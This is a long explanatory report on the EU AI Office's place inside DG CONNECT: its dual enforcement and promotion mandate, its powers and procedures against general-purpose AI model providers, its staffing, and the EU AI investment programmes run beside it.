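# The EU AI Office inside DG CONNECT: enforcing AI rules beside AI investment programmes

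## What is the AI Office, and why was it put inside DG CONNECT?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, under the European Union's AI Act. The Commission created it in early 2024. It is a directorate of DG CONNECT, the Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, rather than an agency or other separate body. DG CONNECT also funds European AI and promotes its use. On its web page, *Communications Networks, Content and Technology*, the department writes, "We support, fund and regulate digital and frontier technologies".

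For its first two years the Office could ask AI companies to cooperate but could not compel them. That changed on 2 August 2026. Under the new powers, which Stan (2026) summarised a few days earlier in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the Office can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to the most advanced ones. A company that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

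### Who answers to whom

The Commission is the EU's executive. It drafts EU laws, which the elected European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) then amend and adopt. It manages most EU spending, and in some fields, such as competition law, it also enforces the rules against companies directly. It is led by 27 commissioners, one from each member state. Each has a portfolio, but they make formal decisions together, as the College.

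Below the commissioners, a permanent civil service works in directorates-general, which are roughly equivalent to ministries. A career official called the director-general runs each one. Directorates-general are divided into directorates, each led by a director, and directorates are divided into units, each led by a head of unit.

An engineer who tests models in the AI Office reports to a head of unit. On the January 2026 organisation chart, the heads of unit report to Lucilla Sioli, the director of the Office, who reports to Roberto Viola, director-general of DG CONNECT since 2015. Viola reports to Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, who has held the digital portfolio since December 2024 and takes matters to the College of Commissioners.

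In the published structure, the most senior official responsible only for enforcement is a head of unit. The officials above that level also oversee promotion. Sioli has units of both kinds. Viola oversees supercomputing and research money as well as the enforcement of EU law on platforms, digital markets and AI, and Virkkunen's portfolio includes building up European technology.

### What the AI Act regulates

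The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products, and the duties depend on how dangerous the use is. The Act bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as software that screens job applicants, and requires labels on deepfakes. National authorities enforce nearly all of these rules. The AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, coordinates the authorities and advises the Commission.

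The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models. These models can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products, so a flaw in one model can appear in thousands of products at once. Every provider has some documentation duties. Stricter rules apply to the most capable models, which are classed as having "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) lists the Commission's examples, which include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

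Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* that the provider of a model in the stricter class must evaluate it and attack it in tests ("red teaming"), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against intruders. The law presumes systemic risk once a model's training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). The Commission can also put a model below that threshold into the class, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts. Novelli and colleagues expected providers below the threshold to challenge such decisions, possibly up to the EU's Court of Justice, and they thought the threshold was already becoming outdated as smaller models became more capable. The Commission can adjust it through secondary legislation unless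 Parliament or the Council objects.

Only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. If it does not act, no national regulator can fine the provider instead. For high-risk products, an authority in one member state may still take up a matter when the authority in another is slow to act. The AI Office also oversees some finished systems that a company builds on its own model, and the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, increased the share of such systems it oversees.

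### The Decision of 24 January 2024

The European Commission set up the AI Office before the AI Act became law. Its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) predates Parliament's final vote on the Act by seven weeks. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, signed the decision, and it took effect on 21 February. In the recitals, which give the reasons for the decision, the Commission wrote that preparations for the Act had to begin as soon as possible.

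Under Article 1, the Office is "part of the administrative structure" of DG CONNECT. Recital 6 makes it subject to the department's annual management plan, which sets out the department's activities, expected outputs and resources. The Office's priorities therefore go into the same plan as supercomputers, mobile networks and media policy, and one director-general is responsible for all of them. According to a footnote, the AI Office is not a "European Office" in the sense of the EU's Financial Regulation, a class of more detached Commission services that includes the Publications Office.

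The Office's first listed tasks concern the AI Act. It is to develop tests and benchmarks for general-purpose models, watch for unforeseen risks, investigate possible infringements and help prepare the Commission's decisions. Its "additional tasks" include working with companies and the start-up community to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI that adds to the EU's competitiveness and growth. It also has to set up forums in which AI providers cooperate on best practice and codes of practice, so some of the companies it may later investigate regularly help it draft these codes.

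The order of the list suggests that enforcement is the main job, but the European Commission wrote no rule saying so. The nine articles of the Decision do not guarantee independence, separate staff or set a procedure for conflicts between the two sets of tasks. The Commission evidently did not see the tasks as competing, since Recital 2 describes a "twin objective" of promoting the uptake of AI and addressing its risks.

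Article 8, which covers funding, ties the Office to DG CONNECT more tightly than the organisation chart does. The Office's officials come from the department's existing staff or are redeployed within it. The Commission pays for other staff by redeploying administrative funds from the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for getting digital technology into use. Operating costs come out of that programme's budget for artificial intelligence, so testing a dangerous model and giving grants to spread AI among small firms draw on the same budget, and whoever plans it has to trade one against the other.

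### A "function" of the Commission

The AI Act treats the Office as even less of a separate body than the Decision does. Article 3(47) defines "AI Office" as "the Commission's function" of contributing to the implementation, monitoring and supervision of AI systems, general-purpose AI models and AI governance. Under the same article, every reference to the AI Office in the Act means the Commission.

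The AI Office is a function of the Commission, so it cannot sign a contract, own anything or appear in court. Any task the Act gives the Office legally belongs to the Commission, and a company that challenges a fine has to sue the Commission. An EU agency, by contrast, has legal personality and usually its own board and executive director. Press coverage often blurs this difference. Greenacre (2024), in *European Commission launches artificial intelligence office to enforce new rules*, called the Office a "new agency" but correctly explained that it would be part of DG CONNECT.

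The definition leaves the European Commission a good deal of freedom in how it organises the Office. The Commission noted in the Decision that it might revise the text once the AI Act became law, and it has since added a sixth unit without new legislation.

### Six units and two advisers

The European Commission's official page for the Office, *European AI Office*, lists the six units and the two advisory posts. Stieffatre's *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence* (May 2024) describes the task of each of the original five units. The clearest evidence of which units enforce the rules is the Commission's recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), which advertises posts on the "enforcement team", mainly in units A.2 and A.3. The rest of the table's right-hand column is a judgement based on the descriptions and names.

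| Unit or post | Work | Enforces or promotes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation and Compliance (A.2) | Uniform application of the AI Act, legal side of investigations | Enforces |
| AI Safety (A.3) | Systemic risks, evaluation of models | Enforces |
| Excellence in AI and Robotics | Support for research and development | Funds and promotes |
| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Coordination of innovation policy | Mostly promotes |
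| AI for Societal Good | Uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis | Promotes |
| AI in Health and Life Science (added after 2024) | AI in medicine and biology | Promotes |
| Lead Scientific Adviser | Scientific guidance to the head of the Office | Both |
| Adviser for International Affairs | Cooperation with other countries | Both |

The chart has two units for enforcement and four for promotion, though the units differ in size and AI Safety is a large one. The enforcement units work together on cases. In its call, the European Commission describes teams of technologists and lawyers who look for infringements, sometimes in joint investigations with member states. It wants specialists in chemical and biological weapons, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and game theory, among other subjects, as well as operations staff to track each supervised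 provider.

Some of the Office's work involves both enforcing the AI Act and promoting AI. The founding Decision includes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI under an authority's supervision, among the tasks of implementing the Act. The European Commission's page on the Office lists access to sandboxes under "Strengthening the development and use of trustworthy AI". Both descriptions are fair, because a sandbox helps a company get its product to market while the authority learns what the product does.

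Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) reported on 30 May 2024 that the Commission was restructuring the former Department A of DG CONNECT into the AI Office. *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*, by Kroet, also described a reorganisation of an existing part of the Commission. Sioli, an EU official since 1997, already led the department as Director for AI and Digital Industry, and she stayed on as head when the new structure took effect on 16 June 2024. The directorate that had looked after Europe's AI industry thus also became its regulator, while keeping its earlier work.

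Kilian Gross's career shows that a DG CONNECT official can work on AI Act enforcement and then on European computing power. According to EBRAINS's *Kilian Gross*, a speaker biography, Gross and his team drafted the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. He then headed Regulation and Compliance and was deputy director of the AI Office. In November 2025, MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025) reported his promotion to another DG CONNECT directorate, which oversees EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing initiative. Such moves are ordinary in the Commission. The appointment also came more than eight months before the Office's coercive powers began, so it is not evidence of a conflict in any formal case.

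### How many people work there

In February 2024 Greenacre reported that the Office would have around 100 staff. By the end of May the planned number had grown to 140, and Kroet reported that some 80 of them had yet to join. About 60 people were therefore in place at the start, most of them presumably from the old directorate.

Filling the other posts took roughly two years. The Office's page, in a version from after 7 May 2026, lists "more than 125" staff. Virkkunen gave a higher figure in a parliamentary reply before August 2026, after a Polish member of Parliament had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to deal with models such as Anthropic's Mythos. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety* (Pisonero Hernández) quotes her answer that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI Safety unit, most of them with a technical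 background. Stan put the unit at 36 people on 28 July. The latest count is again about 40, from a *New York Times* article of 27 September summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

The gap between 36 and "over 40" is small and may reflect different dates or definitions of staff. More importantly, the number covers only AI Safety. The lawyers in Regulation and Compliance also enforce the Act, so the headline of a "36-person team" understates the enforcement staff. The total of 140 is far too high a count of that staff because it includes the four units that fund or promote AI.

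ABC News carried an Associated Press report of 31 July that the EU was adding 38 people to the AI Office to monitor AI companies. In a recruitment call that month, the European Commission estimated about 40 contract posts for enforcement in 2027. These may be largely the same jobs. The first contract lasts one year, with extensions up to six, and the Commission may postpone or cancel the recruitment depending on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. If all 40 arrive and nobody leaves, the Office will have about 180 people, and nearly all of the growth will have been in enforcement.

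### How the Office came to be in the Commission

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not include an AI Office. National authorities would enforce the rules, and a European Artificial Intelligence Board, chaired by the Commission, would coordinate their work. The proposal also had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The Council's position of December 2022 kept the Board and did not call for an office.

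The European Parliament wanted an AI office that was independent of the Commission. Its negotiating position, adopted on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, called for a European Artificial Intelligence Office that would be "an independent body of the Union" with legal personality and a seat in Brussels. A management board would direct the office, with a representative of each member state's supervisory authority and one seat for the Commission. An executive director would run the secretariat.

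The office Parliament proposed would have been weak, however. It would mainly have advised, issued guidance, coordinated joint investigations by national authorities and kept up a dialogue with the developers of "foundation models", the term then used for general-purpose models. Member states would have kept the power to impose fines. The Commission therefore did not take over an independent enforcer for general-purpose AI that Parliament had designed.

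Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a political deal on the Act on 8 December 2023. It provided for an AI Office within the Commission to oversee the most advanced models and enforce the rules for them. Greenacre saw the Office as reflecting Parliament's idea of governing AI at EU level instead of leaving it to the member states. That part of the idea survived, but the Office was given enforcement work Parliament had not planned for it, without the independence Parliament had wanted.

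The Commission had offered to house the Office itself, and Viola explained why in February 2024 at a conference of Digitaleurope, a technology industry association. According to Greenacre, the argument was mostly about expertise. DG CONNECT already had a supercomputing branch, as well as teams for the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest technology companies. Those teams had "plenty of experts in algorithms". On the double mandate of oversight and support for innovation, Viola said it was necessary "to always look at the two sides of the coin".

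The need for expertise was a good reason to put AI enforcement next to other digital enforcement. People who can examine a frontier model are scarce, a new body would have needed years to find them, and the Act's first deadlines were months away. But the same reasoning would have equally supported an office in DG CONNECT with no promotional tasks. Viola offered little beyond the image of the coin to justify combining the two mandates, and he headed the department that stood to gain the new Office.

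The way the Office was launched suggests that it was meant to support industry from the beginning. The Commission announced it in January 2024 in a package to help European start-ups and smaller companies develop AI models. Greenacre reported that the Office's duties would include setting up "AI factories", centres that give companies access to EU supercomputers. When the Commission announced the Office's units in May, a senior European official told Stieffatre that the new structure should improve the analysis of European funding and political coordination. That same day, the EU's Court of Auditors had recommended better coordination in a report on the shortcomings of the EU's AI policy.

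In September 2024, Novelli and colleagues compared three possible arrangements for the AI Office: a place inside a directorate-general, an agency at arm's length from the Commission, and a hybrid with a department in the Commission and one or more agencies beside it. They noted that the first option strengthens the Commission's control over both policy and enforcement. As an example of a department that might take on the work, they gave DG CONNECT's existing directorate for AI and digital industry, which became the AI Office. They preferred the hybrid because they thought it best balanced strengths and weaknesses. They also cited research showing that most EU agencies keep close ties to their "parent" directorate-general, so even an AI agency would probably have remained close to DG CONNECT.

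## What can the AI Office do to a company, and who takes the decision?

Besides demanding documents and testing models, the AI Office can call on a company to fix safety problems or withdraw a general-purpose AI model from the EU market, and can fine a company that refuses. Nearly all of these steps are optional, since the AI Act mostly uses the word "may". The rules on models do not require any of these steps, including the fine, to be made public.

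Many providers also sell products built on their own models, such as chatbots. Since July 2026, a separate set of rules has covered those products. These rules give investigators stronger powers and require the Office to publish its main decisions.

### Who signs

Who decides a case about a model depends on the Commission's internal delegations and on court rulings about them, the best known of which come from competition law. Article 88 does not specify which official acts for the Commission, and neither do the articles that name the AI Office, such as *Article 75a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, because "AI Office" legally means the Commission.

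In 1986, in a case brought by the chemicals company AKZO, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the College of Commissioners may authorise one commissioner to order an inspection, because that is a measure of management. In 1994, in a case about a cartel in the plastic PVC, the Court held that the College itself must adopt a decision finding an infringement. If the same logic holds for AI, case handlers and heads of unit in Regulation and Compliance (A.2) and AI Safety (A.3) would handle daily contact with a provider. Sioli or Viola would sign most information requests, Virkkunen would clear the more intrusive decisions, and the College would adopt the fines. A recall of a major model would almost certainly go to the College too. This division of tasks is an inference from competition practice, and the AI Act does not set it out.

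### Complaints and compliance dialogues

A case can start with the Office's own monitoring. Article 89, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows the Office to take the "necessary actions" to check whether providers comply, including whether they follow approved codes of practice.

A case can also start with a complaint, but only downstream providers, meaning companies that build an AI system on somebody else's model, may file one about a model. They must identify themselves, explain why they qualify and give reasons for the complaint, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Commission handles the complaint confidentially, issues a reference number and tells the complainant if the matter is outside its remit. The page gives no deadline for a reply.

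Ordinary users and campaign groups have no equivalent way to complain about model providers. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to everybody, but it covers AI systems and excludes complaints about model providers' duties. People with a professional link to a provider can use a separate, anonymous whistleblower tool. The scientific panel can also prompt a case by issuing a qualified alert.

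The Office's "first tool of choice" is "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a European Commission web page. The Office has held these dialogues since 2025 and expected to intensify them after August 2026. Formal powers "may" follow if the dialogues are not sufficient, and the officials who hold them are presumably the first to judge whether they are. Starting with dialogue makes sense because an engineer who explains a flaw to another engineer may get it fixed in a week, while a formal case could take a year or more. But outsiders cannot tell whether a problem raised in a dialogue was fixed or dropped.

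### Documents, tests and recalls

The first formal step is usually a request for information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission ask a provider for the documentation it already has to keep, or for anything else needed to assess compliance. The provider must answer the request, which has to state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission does not have to tell anyone else about a request, but its first ones became public. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reported that they went to more than 30 providers.

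If the documents are not enough, the Office may evaluate the model itself. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a qualified alert. The Office must consult the AI Board before either kind of evaluation. In an ordinary case, nobody outside the Commission and the company has to be told about the case before that consultation.

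The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for cases against model providers. To get access to a model, the Commission has to adopt a decision specifying the technical means, conditions and time limit. Access can extend to the source code, the model weights and the servers that host the model, and testers may inspect and change the model's state while they interact with it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the testers try.

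The Commission may hire outside experts for the tests. It can pick them through an open call or from a standing list, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the past 12 months. Such a contract counts against the expert but does not automatically rule them out. The company may object to the choice.

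After testing a model, the Commission may ask the provider to comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to *Article 93* in the European Commission's text of the Act. The Act calls all of these "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

The Commission may ask for measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", and an evaluation requires consulting the Board. If an official never proposes an evaluation, the Commission therefore cannot make this kind of request. It could still fine the company for breaching its safety duties, or ask it to restrict the model, since the article does not make restrictions subject to the same condition.

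Before asking for measures, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission may make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. The case then ends without a fine, and Article 93 does not require the Commission to publish the commitments.

### Opening a case and imposing a fine

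The Commission must open formal proceedings before it can fine a company, which it "may" do under Article 5 of the implementing regulation. It can request information and run evaluations before opening proceedings, so even a long investigation may never become a formal case. Once it has opened proceedings, it can drop them only by a decision. If a downstream provider's complaint led to the proceedings, the Commission must hear that provider before dropping them. Complainants have no such right if the Commission never opened proceedings.

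The Commission can order interim measures before opening proceedings if a first look suggests an infringement and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. These measures could include blocking a model's release. A company might contest this power in court because it appears in the implementing regulation and not in the Act's articles on model cases.

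If the case goes ahead, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings. The company gets access to the file and has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court. Technical compliance dialogues are not on the regulation's list of such steps, though the list is not exhaustive.

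*Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, caps the fine at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Offences include breaking the rules, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to the model and ignoring a request for measures.

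There is no minimum fine. The Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the company made, including under a code of practice. The fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", which allows a wide range of amounts. The Commission informs the AI Board of fines "as appropriate". It would probably announce a large fine, as it does in competition cases, though it would not have to.

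### What the Digital Omnibus added for chatbots and platforms

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed who supervises finished AI systems. Under the new Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises a system if the system's developer, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. A group can therefore no longer avoid the Office by having one subsidiary build the model and another build the chatbot. The Office also alone supervises AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act.

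National authorities still supervise several kinds of system that would otherwise fall to the Office because the same company developed the system and its underlying model. These are AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, AI in critical infrastructure, certain systems from law enforcement, border authorities and financial institutions, and AI for the administration of justice. These exceptions do not apply to the platforms. National authorities also supervise outside companies that only use a system, so they can oversee a bank's use of a chatbot while the Office supervises the chatbot's developer.

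Article 75a gives the Office two ways to request information about these systems. A company does not have to answer a "simple request", but if it does, it must not give incorrect or misleading information. It must answer a request made by formal decision, which the Office can back with fines and daily penalties. The decision must mention the right to have the Court of Justice review it. In both cases the Office must send a copy of the request to the national authority where the company or its representative is based. Under Article 91, which covers models, companies must answer every request.

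The Office can also inspect business premises in the EU, a power that the articles on models do not provide. Its officials may enter the premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company obstructs the officials, national authorities must help them, with the police if necessary. A national judge must authorise the inspection where national law requires it. The Office can also order a company to preserve data and recover its enforcement costs from a company that broke the rules.

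The fines follow the Act's general scale, which Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* summarises. The ceiling is 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million for banned practices, 3% or €15 million for most other infringements, and 1% or €7.5 million for incorrect or misleading information. For larger companies the higher figure counts. The Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties in its rules for setting an amount, but it gives no power to impose them on model providers.

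The larger difference is in what the Office has to do. It still "may" open an investigation but is not obliged to. If it finds that a system breaks the rules, however, it "shall" adopt a decision establishing this. For models, the Commission "may" impose a fine after such a finding, but does not have to. Under Article 75d, the Office must publish its decisions on commitments, non-compliance and penalties, with the names of the parties. As worded, the article also covers decisions to close a case for lack of grounds.

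A national authority with good reason to suspect one of these systems can ask the Office to act. The Office then has four months to announce that it will use its powers or explain why it will not.

### How the Council narrowed the new powers

The Commission had proposed the wider role for its own office in November 2025. The original text covered systems built on a provider's own model and AI in very large platforms, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*. Member states accepted the wider role in principle, then narrowed it over several drafts.

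The first compromise text from the Cypriot presidency of the Council required the Office to open proceedings when it had a reasonable suspicion. The second text only allowed it to, as Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported. The second text also introduced the simple request, which companies may ignore, but it gave the Office inspection powers similar to those in competition law.

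The third draft dealt more with the division of powers between the Office and national authorities. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), an explanatory note of 6 March, shows that the presidency extended the national exceptions to cover law enforcement, border management, the judiciary and financial institutions. If the Office needed access to a public authority's data or AI system, the national regulator would have to assist it. The presidency also added rules on limitation periods, access to the file and the publication of decisions, all taken from the Digital Services Act.

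Ambassadors approved the Council's position on 13 March. Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act* described it as a brake on the Commission's ambitions. According to Mondaq, the mandate's exceptions include critical infrastructure, and inspections would need a judge's permission where national law required it. Parliament adopted its position on 26 March (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It also wanted exceptions, and it added a requirement to give the Office adequate staff, money and technology, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*.

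The Council got most of what it wanted. When the law passed, *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement that the EEAS carried, said the national exceptions clarified the Office's competences. The final text also keeps the assistance rule, the simple request and the word "may". The option not to investigate a suspicious chatbot thus comes from the member states as much as from the Commission. The member states also supplied the duty to publish, which makes that choice harder to hide once a formal case exists.

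### A hypothetical case against a company with €10 billion in turnover

Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion offers a model with systemic risk. Criminals use the model to break into a hospital's network, and the company does not report the incident to the AI Office. A small software firm that builds on the model finds out and complains in January 2027.

The company's maximum fine is €300 million, or 3% of its turnover. Sending an incomplete answer to an information request would be a separate ground for a fine, with the same ceiling. The College could impose the full amount, or €50 million (0.5%) if it considers the company merely careless and gives it credit for later commitments.

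The table follows the case on an invented but plausible timetable. The people in the fourth column are again an inference from competition practice.

| Date | Next step | How the case could stall or end | Who could let it | Who outside the Commission would have to know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2027 | Review of the complaint | It waits in a queue with no deadline | Case handler, head of unit | Nobody |
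| February 2027 | Technical compliance dialogue | Staff accept the company's explanation | Head of unit, director | The company |
| April 2027 | Request for information | Nobody sends it, or staff accept a thin answer | Director, director-general | The company, if it gets a request |
| June 2027 | Evaluation of the model | Officials never propose it to the AI Board | Director-general, commissioner | Nobody |
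| November 2027 | Structured dialogue on measures | The Commission accepts weak commitments and ends the case | Commissioner, College | The company |
| January 2028 | Opening of proceedings | The file stays on a desk | Director-general, commissioner | Nobody |
| June 2028 | Fine | The College postpones it or chooses a small amount | College | The company, and the AI Board "as appropriate" |

The case is easiest to drop unnoticed before January 2028, because until then the Commission can drop it without a closing decision. Delaying it is even easier. If the company finally reports the incident in March 2027, the Commission has until March 2032 to fine it, or longer if formal steps restart the limitation period. A two-year delay would still leave time to impose the fine, but the company may well have replaced the model by then.

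A stalled case would not necessarily be a sign of favouritism. With about 40 people in AI Safety, the Office has to leave some complaints aside, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has a good reason for doing so. The software firm could also go to the press or to a member of Parliament, so the case could become public even if the Commission said nothing.

If the weakness is instead in the company's own chatbot, the ceiling for most infringements is still €300 million, but it rises to €700 million for a banned practice. If the company refuses to let inspectors in, the Office can impose penalties of up to about €1.37 million a day, or some €41 million over 30 days. The software firm that complained about the model might still have only a reference number by May, but a national regulator that suspects the chatbot and sends a reasoned request in January would have an answer by then, with reasons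 if the Office declines to act.

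## Which AI investment programmes run beside the enforcers?

Most of the EU's AI money passes through organisations other than the AI Office. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership that buys and runs supercomputers, handles the computing centres. An executive agency and a support unit of DG CONNECT manage many of the grants. The Office's own part is mainly policy work, coordinating the EU's overall AI plan and promoting the use of AI in industry. The engineers who test models therefore rarely work beside the people who pay out grants, but they share a director with officials whose job is to help European AI grow.

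The total investment is hard to establish. *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026), a study for the think tank Open Future, found that headline figures often mix legal budget ceilings, guarantees, political targets and private pledges. The EU also has no common label for AI spending across its programmes. The European Court of Auditors recommended one in 2024, but the Commission rejected the idea, citing the cost and the burden.

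### The AI Continent Action Plan

The Commission presented the AI Continent Action Plan on 9 April 2025. The plan is a communication, a non-binding policy paper, and has no budget of its own. *The European AI Office*, on the EU's open data portal (data.europa.eu), names the AI Office as the plan's coordinator and lists five fields of action. Four are computing power, data, skills and the adoption of AI. The fifth combines "reducing regulatory burdens" with help in implementing the AI Act, so the Office's work on the Act is also part of the growth plan it coordinates.

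InvestAI aims to mobilise €200 billion, the largest sum in the EU's AI policy. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced it in Paris in February 2025. As Warso and Keseru show, €150 billion of the €200 billion was a pledge from private companies and investors, which the EU would "top up" with €50 billion. InvestAI includes a €20 billion facility for gigafactories. The Commission signed a memorandum on the facility with the European Investment Bank and the European Investment Fund in December 2025, but it did not fix anyone's contribution. In June 2026 the facility still had no final legal or financial structure.

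### AI factories

The AI factories offer supercomputer time and support. EuroHPC operates them under Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173, which the Council amended in June 2024 to include them. EuroHPC selected 19 sites in three rounds between December 2024 and October 2025, and another 13 "antennas" give other regions access. In April 2026, a Commission text published by PubAffairs Bruxelles as *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones* described all 19 factories as deployed.

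The AI factories have no separate EU budget figure. The Commission is targeting up to €10 billion for supercomputers and AI factories together from 2021 to 2027, counting EU, national and private money. The EU's own contribution to EuroHPC is capped at €4.12 billion, up from €3.08 billion in 2021, and the new cap also covers the gigafactories. If the first €1 billion for gigafactories comes out of it, about €3.1 billion remains for everything else EuroHPC does.

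Warso and Keseru point out that a member state can pay its share of an AI factory with EU money, from regional funds or from its allocation under the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund.

### AI gigafactories

A gigafactory is meant for training frontier models and would have 100,000 or more advanced AI processors. The Council provided the legal basis in Regulation (EU) 2026/150, which amended the EuroHPC rules again. The regulation took effect on 20 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital laws. The Commission had planned to open the call for bids by the end of 2025, as TelcoTitans' *EC's AI Gigafactory timetable is already slipping* reported. It opened the call on 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office's powers over model providers began.

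The call for AI gigafactories covers up to seven sites and has a headline value of €30 billion, of which only about €1 billion is committed (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*). That €1 billion comes from the EU's current long-term budget, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). The EU envisages another €4 billion, which depends on the budget after 2027. Member states that take part must at least match the EU's share.

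That would bring public money to about €10 billion, the figure in Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. The Commission hopes private investors will add another €20 billion. The EU money approved so far is about 3% of that €30 billion total. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* gives the EU share as €5 billion, which evidently includes the €4 billion still unapproved. France plans to contribute €100 million, according to the same article.

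The EU will promise to buy computing time from the centres once they are running, but it will not pay to build them. Its promise can be worth up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, or €510 million if that infrastructure costs €3 billion, and the states must promise at least as much as the EU. Private partners have to finance the construction, but these promises guarantee part of their future income. The Commission wants the centres to operate by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026), so most of the EU's money will probably not be spent before then.

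### Apply AI and GenAI4EU

The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, another communication, is meant to get more companies, especially small ones, and public bodies to use AI. The Commission has credited it with dozens of funding calls worth up to €1 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. Little of this money may be new. Warso and Keseru found that the Commission had already set a goal in 2018 of at least €1 billion a year for AI, from the same programmes that now pay for Apply AI.

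GenAI4EU, which the Commission announced in January 2024, supports new uses of generative AI in 14 industrial sectors and the public sector. It too has no budget line of its own, and draws on Horizon Europe, the Digital Europe Programme and the European Innovation Council, which backs start-ups. Adding up the budgets of Apply AI, GenAI4EU and the programmes that fund them would therefore count some money two or three times.

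The AI Office promotes both initiatives on its web page. It also works with companies and public bodies through the Apply AI Alliance, which the European Commission calls the main coordination forum for AI providers, industry leaders, academia and the public sector. The Office may also supervise the models of some of these providers.

### Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme under Regulation (EU) 2021/695, has no budget line for AI. It funds AI projects mostly through its part for digital technology, industry and space, but also in health, climate and other fields. Science|Business' *AI tops €550M digital R&D agenda in Horizon Europe, leaked document shows* describes a leaked draft that included €3 million to support the AI Office in its "function to promote an innovative ecosystem of trustworthy AI". This small sum of research money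 would have paid directly for the Office's promotional work.

The Digital Europe Programme, under Regulation (EU) 2021/694, has a dedicated AI objective. It helps pay for innovation hubs that advise companies and for facilities where developers test products. The Commission allocated €1.3 billion to the programme's 2025–2027 work plan. That sum covers cloud infrastructure, data spaces and cybersecurity as well as AI, although the title of Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued Digital Europe Programme including EUR 1.3 billion investment* continues "in artificial intelligence". The programme's AI budget also pays the AI Office's operating costs.

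The Commission and its executive agencies deal directly with grant recipients in both programmes. The European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA) manages the digital part of Horizon Europe and parts of Digital Europe. DG CONNECT runs some calls itself. The European Commission's *AI Continent* (2025), a Digital Europe call for proposals, came from DG CONNECT's Programme Implementation unit (R.5), which is part of the resources directorate, not the AI Office.

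### Who runs what

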